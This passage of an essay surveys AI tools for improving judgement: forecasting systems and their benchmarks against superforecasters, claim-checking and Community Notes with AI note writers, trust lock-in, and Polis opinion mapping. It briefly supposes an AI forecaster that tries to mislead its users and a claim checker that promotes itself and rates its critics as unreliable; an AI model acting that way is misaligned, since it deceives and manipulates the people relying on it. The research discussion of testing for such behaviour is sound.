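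The difference shrinks as a tool gets closer to its users, because either the committee or its sponsoring department can refuse it. IFP's main example of accelerating a defensive technology, Operation Warp Speed, delivered a covid vaccine in nine months, more than ten times the normal speed. It used market incentives, a strategy across the whole US government and streamlined regulation, which no outside team could have arranged alone.

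Vaintrob acknowledges that acting alone also risks the unilateralist's curse, in which the group that most overestimates the benefits of acting is likely to go first. Suppose ten teams could each build a tool that would do harm, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. If a majority had to agree before anyone built it, the chance would be about 1 in 7,000. Real teams share many assumptions and tend to be wrong together, which narrows the gap, but a team considering a potentially dangerous tool still has good reason to ask what the others think and why they haven't built it.

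When anyone can start a project, people also duplicate each other's work. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) published *FLAWS*, which tests whether AI systems can find errors planted in scientific papers. Within about a year, Nguyen and colleagues, Litvak, and Zubeldia and colleagues had published similar tests. Some of this repetition was useful. The best systems in Nguyen and colleagues' test and in Litvak's each caught about 71 per cent of the errors, even though the two tests used different papers. Zubeldia and colleagues added copies without planted errors to measure false alarms.

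The overlap has been less useful in policy analysis. In November 2025, *POLIS-Bench* called a dedicated benchmark for the field "both necessary and urgent". In April 2026, *PolicyLLM* tested how well models understand policies, and in September *GPS-Bench* tested whether they can predict which policies will pass and whom they will affect. Neither of the later two measures whether a model can find a flaw in a government's reasoning, so the team in the example would still have to build its own test.

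## AI forecasting systems and what has improved them

Forecasting is a good test of the acceleration strategy because researchers can eventually compare forecasts with what happened. This lets them measure how good the tools are and check whether improvements came from work on forecasting or from better general models.

This section is about judgmental forecasting, which means estimating the chance of events, such as a war or a change in the law, when there is too little data for standard statistics. A forecaster has to research the situation, weigh the evidence and give a probability.

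### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually measure forecasting accuracy with the Brier score, which is (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. Researchers average the score over many questions, since a single result could be luck.

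The Brier score rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If an event's true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Lower scores are better, and only the first term depends on p, so the best expected score comes from setting p equal to q.

The second term depends only on the question. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for an event with a 1 per cent chance, so everyone gets good scores on a set of nearly certain questions. Brier scores from different question sets can therefore be compared only after adjusting for difficulty. Some tests add up the squared errors for every possible answer, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question.

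### From a question to a probability

Mantic, a forecasting start-up, gives the example "Will the United States attack Venezuela before 2026?" in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (March 2026), a guest post for the AI company Thinking Machines. A typical system would handle this question in five steps. The numbers below are invented.

1. Retrieval: AI agents search for current information, such as the military build-up in the Caribbean, President Trump's statements and the health of the Venezuelan economy. They summarise it for the model that will make the forecast.
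2. Reasoning: the model works through the evidence. The forecasting platform Metaculus uses a standard prompt that asks how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be no or yes. Mantic's model instead describes several scenarios for when an attack might come and gives each a weight. The chance of an attack before the deadline follows from those.
3. Independent estimates: the system repeats the forecast, perhaps with different models, and gets 0.22, 0.25, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.40.
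4. Aggregation: the simplest method is to take the median, 0.28. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that uses another AI agent to reconcile the estimates.
5. Calibration: suppose events that the system rated at 28 per cent have happened only 20 per cent of the time. A method called Platt scaling corrects this by converting the forecast to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplying by one constant and adding another. The builders fit both constants to past results. If they are 1.5 and 0, then 0.28 becomes 0.20.

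In this example, calibration improves the Brier score from about 0.08 to 0.04 if there is no attack, and worsens it from 0.52 to 0.64 if there is one. It improves the average score only if the system is still making the same mistake. Bot makers disagree about whether such corrections help, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) removed or replaced the parts of one such system in turn while keeping the same model, GPT-5.4. Every change made the forecasts worse. But the test used only 37 events, too few to say which parts matter most.

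### How AI compares with people

In 2024, Halawi and colleagues built a system with retrieval that approached the accuracy of a human crowd, and Schoenegger and colleagues found that a group of models could rival a human crowd. By mid-2025, the best models were apparently ahead of the crowd but still well behind experts, according to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025).

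*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison, and it keeps adding new questions. Each round has 500 questions, half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and half generated by software from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year.

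AI systems caught up sooner than that pace implied. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgement about one-off events.

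The human forecasts are a weak basis for this comparison. The superforecasters made them in July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with models that answered different questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of how they normally work. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

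ForecastBench also shows its forecasters a recent market price for each market question. Dominus (2026) checked in *The Copier Line* whether any entry improved on that price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

Weaker systems forecast much better when they can see the market price. On an index where always answering 50 per cent scores 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The questions that matter most to a government in an AI crisis may have no market, so officials can learn less than it seems from a good score on questions with a price.

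Metaculus avoids the outdated human baseline by having its professional forecasters, called Pros, answer some of the same new questions as the bots each season. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. The bots had 90 minutes for each question and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts, while the Pros had three days and could discuss the questions. Metaculus chose a team of ten bots based on their results on the questions the Pros didn't answer, then combined each team's forecasts.

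On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. If the bots say 60 per cent, the Pros say 75 per cent and the event happens, the bots score −22. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for every season with a human team:

| Season | Bot team's score against Pros | Pros significantly ahead? |
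|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

These results rule out a gap as large as the one in 2025, but they don't prove that the teams are equal. In spring 2026 the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4. The best individual forecasters are still human. Four of the ten Pros outscored every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding bots to a team helps only up to a point, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.1.

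Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with the public. In August 2026, with the summer contest still under way, they held first place and five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

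For questions about current events that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as a team of the best human forecasters, and much faster.

### How much came from better general models

Mantic says that more capable general models drove this progress and that better forecasting systems accelerated it. If general models explained all of it, funders of forecasting tools could have waited and got the same result. Several experiments make it possible to estimate the contribution of forecasting systems, because they keep the underlying model fixed and change only the system around it or how developers train it.

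Mantic used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions whose outcomes were known. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained another open model, GLM-4.5-Air, in a similar way, but also trained it to search for its own evidence. They tested it on 230 later events, forecasting most of them at several dates before they resolved.

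| Base model | Measure | Before | After scaffolding alone | After reinforcement learning | A strong general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Metaculus baseline score (higher is better) | 38.6 | – | 45.8 | Slightly below 45.8 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Brier score over all answers (lower is better) | 0.731 | 0.671 | 0.626 | 0.624 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

Both scores in the first row include Mantic's research and forecasting tools. Without them, training improved gpt-oss-120b by only 3 points, and the model never reached the 38.6 that the untrained version scored with them. Research and tools therefore contributed more than training alone, and they also made training more effective.

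Ye and colleagues gave the same collected articles to different models to measure how much of their gain came from finding better articles and how much from making better forecasts. Articles found by the trained model improved every model's Brier score, but by only 0.011 to 0.016. With identical articles, the trained model beat the original by about 0.06, so roughly four-fifths of the improvement came from turning evidence into better probabilities. More than half of this advantage remained when neither model had any articles, which suggests that training had largely corrected the model's tendencies in choosing probabilities.

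The trained model was still well behind the prediction market. On (geometric) average, it gave the actual outcome about a third less probability than the market did at the time. It was at some disadvantage because it could read only archived news.

Other experiments found that a small, specially trained model can match a larger one. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter model in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a specially trained 32-billion-parameter model beat a larger one without that training. Taking the median of repeated forecasts from the original model gave much less improvement than the training did. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested its own fine-tuned model and GPT-5.1 in the same system. The fine-tuned model reduced forecasting error by 9.3 per cent and GPT-5.1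 by 5.8 per cent.

Targeted training can also make forecasts worse. Ye and colleagues retrained GLM-4.5-Air with an earlier method that had taught models to forecast from articles chosen for them. When the retrained model had to do its own research, it searched less than the original, and its Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765.

Other tests kept the method fixed and changed the model, and newer models made surprisingly little difference. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models on 3,000 questions without letting them search. Newer or more expensive versions of Claude did not do significantly better. Metaculus gave 65 bots the same simple prompt. OpenAI's o3, the clear leader in the second quarter of 2025, scored 8.5 in spring 2026, compared with 8.6 for GPT-5.2 and 11.3 for GPT-5.1, and the uncertainty ranges for all three scores overlapped. Letting a model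 reason for longer did improve its results in all eight pairs that Metaculus tested.

Yet between those two seasons the best bots almost closed a 20-point gap with the Pros, most likely because newer models make better use of scaffolding. Metaculus's best simple bot came first in the first quarter of 2025, second in the next quarter, 14th that autumn and 18th in spring 2026, as more elaborate bots overtook it. Metaculus's *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*, conducted after the autumn 2025 tournament, likewise concluded that scaffolding matters much more once everyone has a frontier model.

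Metaculus's rankings exaggerate this somewhat, because its own bots had to keep the same model all season while other builders could switch to a newer one. Among the bots whose makers answered its spring survey, nine of the top ten used GPT-5.4, so some of their advantage over Metaculus's bots must have come from the model.

General models and scaffolding improve each other's results, so progress can't be divided between them in fixed percentages. A more useful measure for the strategy is how far ahead targeted work puts a forecasting system. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that specialised systems were about nine months ahead of general models. By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) put the lead at about six months and predicted that general models would match top humans by the end of the year. Both are rough estimates by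 the same observer. At the ForecastBench pace of 0.016 Brier points a year, a lead of six to nine months is worth about 0.008 to 0.012 points, or roughly half the gap between models and superforecasters in October 2025.

That lead will only become a speed-up once someone applies the method to a current model. Ye and colleagues brought a July 2025 model up to the level of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came out in February 2026, but they published in October 2026, when Sonnet had already been available for eight months. Their trained model is smaller, so it may be cheaper to run, but it didn't make that level of accuracy available any earlier.

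A better reason to train a separate forecaster, Mantic found, is that it makes different mistakes from other models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that combining them helped little. The best mixture of five forecasts on Mantic's test questions included two from its trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

### Making questions and testing on the past

Human forecasting platforms produce too few questions to train a model well, and waiting for new events takes weeks or months. Researchers therefore have AI systems write and resolve the questions. One model reads a news report published after a second model's training data ends. It writes a question that the report answers, with a deadline and a rule for deciding the result. The second model forecasts the answer using only earlier news, and a program scores the forecast.

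*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used this method to make about 50,000 questions. A later version of the work, *Curating the Future*, found that training on the raw questions made the models worse, while training on a carefully filtered set made them better.

Researchers can also get more training examples from each event by asking for forecasts on several dates as news accumulates. Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 events into 3,965 examples this way. A model trained with only one date per event had a Brier score of 0.668, compared with 0.626 for one trained on the full set. Using several dates helped most for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

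Their work also shows that forecasting can need different methods from coding or mathematics. A common form of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same question and divides each reward by how much the rewards vary. Ye and colleagues proved that this division can change the probabilities a model learns to report. In their runs it made the model overconfident but hardly changed how often the answer it rated most likely was right, so a company that only counted right answers could easily miss the problem. This fits Finnveden's suggestion that people can advance "understanding" separately from "building", since fixing this fault does little for a model that writes code.

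Testing a model on events that happened after its training data ends is called past-casting. It gives researchers results in hours, but later information can leak into the test:

- A news site may have updated an old article after the event, or a search engine may rank pages by what later proved important.
- The model may have seen the outcome after all, if its developers added newer training data than they reported.
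- The question itself can give away the answer. If a model writes questions only about things that made the news, "Will the finance minister resign by June?" is more likely to resolve yes than the same question would have been at the time.

Halawi and colleagues dealt with the first problem by allowing only a few websites whose articles were easy to date, which cut their system off from most of the web. Several newer projects search a fixed archive instead. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which Ye and colleagues used, lets a model search the archive as it stood on each forecast date.

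Finnveden points out in a 2024 essay for Forethought that researchers don't have to date articles perfectly. If they wrongly label an old article as new, the model only loses some evidence. The dangerous error is labeling a new article as old. He also suggests training on data in chronological order, so that one run would produce a series of models, each trained only on data up to a certain date. Developers would have to commit to this before an expensive run, so he wants people to try it on small models first.

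Metaculus doesn't accept past-casting, which tests bots on questions that have already resolved, as proof that bots equal superforecasters. Its review, *AI Forecasting in 2026*, notes that many papers making this claim report problems with answers leaking to the bots. Live tests are slower but less prone to leaks. *FutureWorld* (2026) also uses live questions for training, updating a model each day as answers come in. Accuracy generally rose over eight days, but a daily cycle only works for questions that resolve almost immediately.

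### Forecasts over months and years

Finnveden expects forecasting systems to learn differently depending on how far ahead they predict. For events in the next few days, AI systems can write, answer and resolve enormous numbers of questions, so training can give a model useful instincts that nobody can put into words.

There will be less data for forecasts of one to twelve months. Researchers could still have AI systems try different ways of reasoning, find out which lead to better forecasts, and train other models to use them.

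For forecasts more than a year ahead, there is almost no ground truth to train on, so developers would have to rely on people's judgement of the model's reasoning. Finnveden would use medium-range forecasts to learn which arguments are reliable. People would have to understand these lessons, such as how well arguments from analogy tend to work, because nobody could tell whether an unexplained trick that works over six months would still work over ten years. He also wants tests in which an AI system tries to mislead its users. If people can't spot the deception in a six-month forecast, they shouldn't assume they would spot it in a longer one.

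The benchmarks provide little evidence about forecasting at this long range. In the spring, Metaculus's bots forecast events that resolved within about five months. Of the 90 market questions the superforecasters answered for ForecastBench in July 2024, only 57 had resolved by August 2026, so even its scores leave out many of the slowest questions. Half of ForecastBench's market questions also had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100 per cent, meaning the crowd considered them nearly settled.

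A forecaster can have a good average score and still make serious mistakes about rare disasters. Suppose many possible disasters each have a true probability of 5 per cent. By the formula above, a forecaster who says 1 per cent would have an expected Brier score only 0.0016 worse than one who says 5 per cent. That difference is a tenth of a year's progress on ForecastBench, but the first forecaster is underestimating the danger fivefold. It would take about 460 independent questions of this kind for the expected difference to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and there haven't been 460 comparable cases of a new technology that threatens civilisation.

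Human forecasters have the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 short-term forecasts made in 2022 by superforecasters and subject experts, who had also forecast risks over much longer periods. The two groups were about equally accurate, which gave no reason to prefer either group's view of the long-term risks.

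Researchers can check forecasts for contradictions before the outcomes are known, although consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong. For example, the chance that two events both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one. *OpenForecaster*, from the same project as the 50,000 generated questions, tested models on predictions running to 2028. Training reduced contradictions by 15 per cent on one overall measure and 4 per cent on another, but it made the model's probabilities for an event and its opposite less consistent.

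Advocates of the strategy most need good forecasts of AI progress, which superforecasters predicted badly in Todd's comparison. Alexander writes that the best AI forecasters have the same bias, and that it recurs every year. In summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by the end of the year, and AI solved one. One surprise at 5 per cent proves little, but a run of errors in the same direction suggests that methods that work for elections and interest rates don't work well for a field changing this fast.

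Decision makers also need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they take a given action. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The specialists he spoke to expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the top superforecasters at this kind of forecasting.

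An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead. Suppose a government asks how likely a serious AI accident is if it suspends a new model. Governments are more likely to suspend a model after seeing warning signs, so the forecast could be high even if suspensions prevent accidents. To learn the effect of the suspension itself, the forecaster has to compare cases with the same warning signs, some where the model is suspended and some where it isn't. AI systems could make the hundreds of related forecasts this requires. At least one company is trying something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works.

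In the real world, nobody can observe what would have happened after a different decision. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again. The results could show how much less accurate a system is at predicting the effects of a choice than at predicting events, although the gap may be larger outside a game.

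## Tools that check claims and track reliability

Most public claims never get checked, because checking a claim takes much longer than making one. In December 2025, Forethought sketched five AI tools that could make checking quick enough to become routine.

| Tool | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Context notes | Add short, sourced corrections to misleading content anywhere on the internet | Getting platforms and browsers to adopt it |
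| Rhetoric highlighting | Flag sentences that persuade by misleading, or that misrepresent a cited work | The cost of checking every sentence |
| Reliability tracking | Rate public figures and organisations on their past facts, predictions and promises | Vague claims, disputed facts and lawsuits |
| Provenance tracing | Show the chain of sources behind a claim and how reliable each one is | Errors that build up along the chain |
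| Epistemic virtue tests | Score AI systems on traits such as calibration, bias and flattery | Developers who train for the test |

Forethought estimates that writing a note on a short post would cost between 1 and 10 cents, which is trivial if thousands read it. Highlighting rhetoric for a single reader would cost far more. An hour's reading contains about 600 sentences, and checking them all thoroughly might take 3 million tokens (word fragments), which would cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds. That could still be worthwhile for a text with many readers or high stakes.

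Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from speakers lying less because lies would make them look bad. Community Notes, the correction system on X, provides some evidence for this. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter et al., 2026) cites a study in which notes roughly doubled the odds that authors would delete misleading posts, though this is a weaker result than stopping them from writing the posts at all.

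The tests of AI systems would often change one detail and check whether the answer changes too. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) did this with AI fact-checkers, changing only the job of the person who posted a claim, such as from accountant to line cook. An apparent bias in a smaller model turned out to be a statistical artefact, but a 32-billion-parameter model showed a small effect that held up on 792 new claims.

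### Tracing one false claim

Before the November 2026 US midterms, the Washington Post asked six chatbots to make voter guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT's guide for one address in Missouri included a US Senate race that didn't exist. Schaul and Duncan (2026) report in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* that errors like this often came from websites that seemed to be partly AI-made.

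Suppose a reader checks the Missouri claim with a provenance tool. The websites here are invented, but the steps mostly follow Forethought's sketch:

1. The tool splits the guide into separate claims and picks out "Missouri elects a US senator in November 2026". It labels this a factual claim that the chatbot took from elsewhere.
2. It follows the chatbot's citation to website A, which cites website B, which cites A. Website C has nearly the same wording and no source, so the tool infers that C probably copied the others.
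3. It lowers its trust in all three because none leads to original evidence. If each site independently made such a mistake one time in ten, all three would be wrong together only one time in a thousand. If two of them copied the third, they would all be wrong one time in ten.
4. It looks for a source outside the loop and finds the state's official candidate list, which has no Senate race. It shows the reader the conflict and stores the result for the next person who asks.

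A reliability tracker would then collect website A's old statements, separate factual claims from predictions and promises, and compare each with primary sources or later events. If 30 of 200 sampled statements about ballots were wrong, the tracker could warn readers that the site's error rate on this topic is about 15 per cent, give or take 5 points. The site might still be reliable on other topics, such as sport.

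Both tools could make mistakes. If a tool works in five steps, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, all five will be right only 77 per cent of the time. Readers therefore need to see the chain of sources as well as the verdict.

Researchers have already compiled a track record of this kind for chatbots. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven AI products using questions from popular Google searches. In October, 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 per cent could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can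 mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported the findings for NPR, the US public broadcaster, that November.

These questions are easy compared with others the acceleration strategy involves, since an official source usually has the answer. A tracker should keep separate records for each topic and product, because someone who knew only the average error rate would trust Claude too much on voting rules and ChatGPT too little.

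### How Community Notes chooses what to show

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a Twitter pilot called Birdwatch. Its designers recall in Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes* that many people didn't want a technology or media company deciding what was misleading. Volunteers instead write notes and rate one another's, and an algorithm picks the notes that people with different views find helpful.

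Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the original formula. A rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, and the algorithm predicts it as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general mean, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is after allowing for the other terms. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n describe the rater and the note, and their product is positive when the two viewpoints match and negative when they clash. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without data on anyone's politics, but the viewpoint factor closely matches the left-right divide.

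The estimation penalises large values of μ, i_u and i_n five times as heavily as large viewpoint factors, so the algorithm explains as much of the ratings as it can by viewpoint before increasing the note's own term, i_n. In the original version, Twitter showed a note if i_n was at least 0.40.

Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and the viewpoint factor is −0.8 for left-leaning raters and 0.8 for right-leaning ones. Note A has a note term of 0.3 and a viewpoint factor of −0.5, so 90 per cent of left-leaning raters find it helpful but only 10 per cent of right-leaning ones do. Note B has a note term of 0.5 and a viewpoint factor of 0, so 70 per cent of each side find it helpful. If 19 of every 20 raters lean left, note A gets 86 per cent approval and note B gets 70 per cent. Twitter's first rule required 84 per cent approval, so it would have shown only note A, whereas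 the new rule shows only note B.

Wojcik and colleagues compared the two rules in a survey experiment. Notes chosen by the new kind of algorithm made people 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading post, compared with 22 per cent for notes chosen by the old rule. In a second survey, which tested the version Twitter adopted, notes made people about 26 per cent less likely to agree, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. But notes had no significant effect on whether people called the post "accurate". The researchers suspect that many people accept a correction and still feel that the post expresses a larger truth.

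Agreement between opponents is only a proxy for truth. It seems to work well when there are good sources. One study cited by Miller and colleagues found that 97 per cent of a sample of notes on covid vaccines were entirely accurate. But requiring agreement also keeps many good notes from appearing. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that the algorithm hid a substantial share of helpful notes. If raters split along political lines over whether a new AI model is dangerous, readers may see no note.

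### What AI writers have added

X began letting AI systems propose Community Notes in September 2025, while people still decided which ones appeared. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that from then until March 2026, 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4 per cent of all notes and 13.9 per cent of those X showed. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

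X's own AI writer wrote 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of those shown in June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues, who built it. One model predicts which posts are likely to earn a helpful note, two versions of X's Grok model research and draft notes, and other models reject weak drafts. The system also deletes notes that get poor early ratings, to save volunteers' time.

The number of notes shown each day rose by 86 per cent in the year after AI writers arrived. If X's AI writer still produced 52 per cent of them in September, the number from everyone else had fallen by about a tenth. AI notes therefore seem to have mostly added to human ones, while replacing some.

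It is harder to tell whether AI notes are better than human ones. R Street found that X showed 18.0 per cent of AI notes and 8.9 per cent of human notes, but AI writers choose different posts and lose their quota if too few of their notes succeed. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. X showed 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human ones.

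That comparison put the AI writer at a disadvantage because it had access to a post only after enough users had flagged it. Its notes usually came later and got fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. In individual ratings, AI notes scored about 10 percentage points higher among left-leaning and neutral raters, but about 1 point higher among right-leaning ones. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes still scored significantly higher on average, though they weren't significantly more likely to qualify for display. Their advantage was largest on topics such as health and conspiracy theories, and close to zero on posts about AI-generated content.

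AI has sped up writing notes much more than judging them. R Street found that AI and human notes both took a median of about six hours to get a verdict, and most notes never got one. Forethought proposes using AI to predict which notes people will agree on, so that notes can appear before enough people have rated them. That would remove the slowest step, but readers would have to trust a prediction of agreement until the ratings came in.

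### Effects on what people believe

A fact-checker can be accurate without making its users' beliefs more accurate. In a 2024 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, Americans judged 40 political headlines, half of them true, and some participants saw verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that the model correctly identified 90 per cent of the false headlines. It confirmed only 15 per cent of the true ones, called 20 per cent false and was unsure about the other 65 per cent.

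The verdicts didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, and the wrong verdicts changed what people believed. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested a live chatbot set up for fact-checking, which could search the web and answer follow-up questions. This chatbot did help people judge headlines, though wrong verdicts still misled them. The newer experiment also used more recent headlines, so it's unclear which change contributed most to the improvement.

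The benefit may also last only as long as people keep using the tool. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with AI made people believe less misinformation but gave them no lasting skill at spotting it. If users keep relying on a checker and follow it even when it is wrong, their choice of checker matters a great deal.

### Trust lock-in

People adopt tools they trust, and a widely used tool tends to gain more trust. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that this loop could entrench a bad tool. Someone with a political agenda might build a claim checker that only appears neutral. A more likely problem is a mediocre product that arrives first and, for commercial reasons, recommends itself over better rivals. Users who rely on a checker to decide what is credible may have no independent way to notice its flaws, especially if it also rates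 its critics as unreliable.

Advocates conclude that good tools should come early, because some tool will gain the first-mover advantage and careful builders who hold back would leave it to someone else. Forethought adds that building a good misinformation tracker currently takes editorial judgement, which responsible groups tend to have more of. Once AI does most of the development, anyone with enough computing power could build a powerful tracker.

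This argument works only if rushing doesn't damage the tool too much. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a careful team has a 40 per cent chance of winning the public's trust before a rival does. Its tool has an 80 per cent chance of deserving that trust, compared with 30 per cent for the rival's. The public then has a 50 per cent chance of getting a trustworthy tool. Now suppose rushing raises the team's chance of winning to 70 per cent. If it also lowers the chance that the team's tool deserves trust to 50 per cent, the public's chance of getting a trustworthy tool falls to 44 per cent. If rushing lowers it only to 70 per cent, the public's chance rises to 58 per cent. Being better than the likely rival is therefore not a sufficient reason to rush.

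Community Notes suggests that starting early but delaying the wide release can reduce this trade-off. Twitter tested the system on a limited group for almost two years before showing notes to the wider public, and during that time it replaced its first rule after finding it easy to manipulate. If Twitter had launched that rule everywhere in 2021, people might have come to see notes as partisan. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted the design, so early choices can affect other platforms too.

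General chatbots, though, may already be the first claim checkers that many people trust. In a survey that Schaul and Duncan cite, two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. A new tool would have to replace chatbots for this purpose or improve them, and Forethought's honesty tests would help with the latter.

### Open auditing

Forethought mainly proposes to counter trust lock-in by making tools open to inspection, so outsiders can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. It suggests public-spirited groups with little money could test other people's tools, which may cost less than building their own.

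X publishes the Community Notes algorithm and the data behind it. R Street, Indicator, and Li and Bakker all relied on this data. According to one submission to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, public criticism of slow notes prompted X to test a new scoring method in November 2025.

Chatbots are harder to audit because outsiders can repeat the questions but can't inspect how a company's system produced the answers. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in the voting test because part of the test used the company's developer interface. The nonprofit behind the test replied that it got comparable results on the website.

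Even open data doesn't settle every dispute, as the conflicting success rates for AI notes show. Users may also not hear about an audit, or not believe it. Someone who trusts a partisan checker may ask it whether the auditor is reliable. Audits are therefore most useful before a tool is widely trusted, when poor results can still delay its release or lead users to choose another tool.

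## Tools for group deliberation

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about what to do, so Forethought also proposes "fast facilitation" tools. These would help a group quickly see where its members agree and disagree, and reach decisions everyone can accept. Existing early versions include opinion-mapping software, which finds statements that people on different sides already support, and AI mediators, which write new statements for a group to agree on.

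### Opinion mapping

The best-known opinion-mapping software is Polis, which dates from 2012. An organiser writes some short statements about an issue, and participants see them one at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to each other, but they can add statements for others to vote on. Polis then works in four steps:

1. It puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement.
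2. It finds the two directions in which people's voting patterns differ most (a method called principal component analysis) and uses them to draw a map. People who vote alike end up close together.
3. It divides the people on the map into two to five opinion groups.
4. For each statement, it estimates every group's rate of agreement as (agree + 1)/(votes + 2), then multiplies the rates together. The statements with the highest products have the most consensus.

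*Group Informed Consensus*, from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, explains that the added numbers set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and stop a few early votes from producing extreme rates. Because the software multiplies the rates, one small group that unites against a statement can keep the statement's score low.

Suppose 40 people vote, and Polis sorts them into groups of 30 and 10:

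| Statement | Agree in group of 30 | Agree in group of 10 | Total | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 | 1 | 30 | 30/32 × 2/12 = 0.16 |
| B | 20 | 7 | 27 | 21/32 × 8/12 = 0.44 |
| C | 20 | 6 | 26 | 21/32 × 7/12 = 0.38 |

A wins the overall count 30 to 27, but B wins on consensus. Community Notes works similarly, but it places people on a scale, while Polis puts them in separate groups.

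The winner can depend on how Polis divides people into groups. Suppose it splits the 30 people into two groups of 15. If all 15 people in one group and 5 in the other support B, while 10 in each group support C, B's score falls to 0.22 and C's to 0.24, so C now wins even though nobody has changed a vote.

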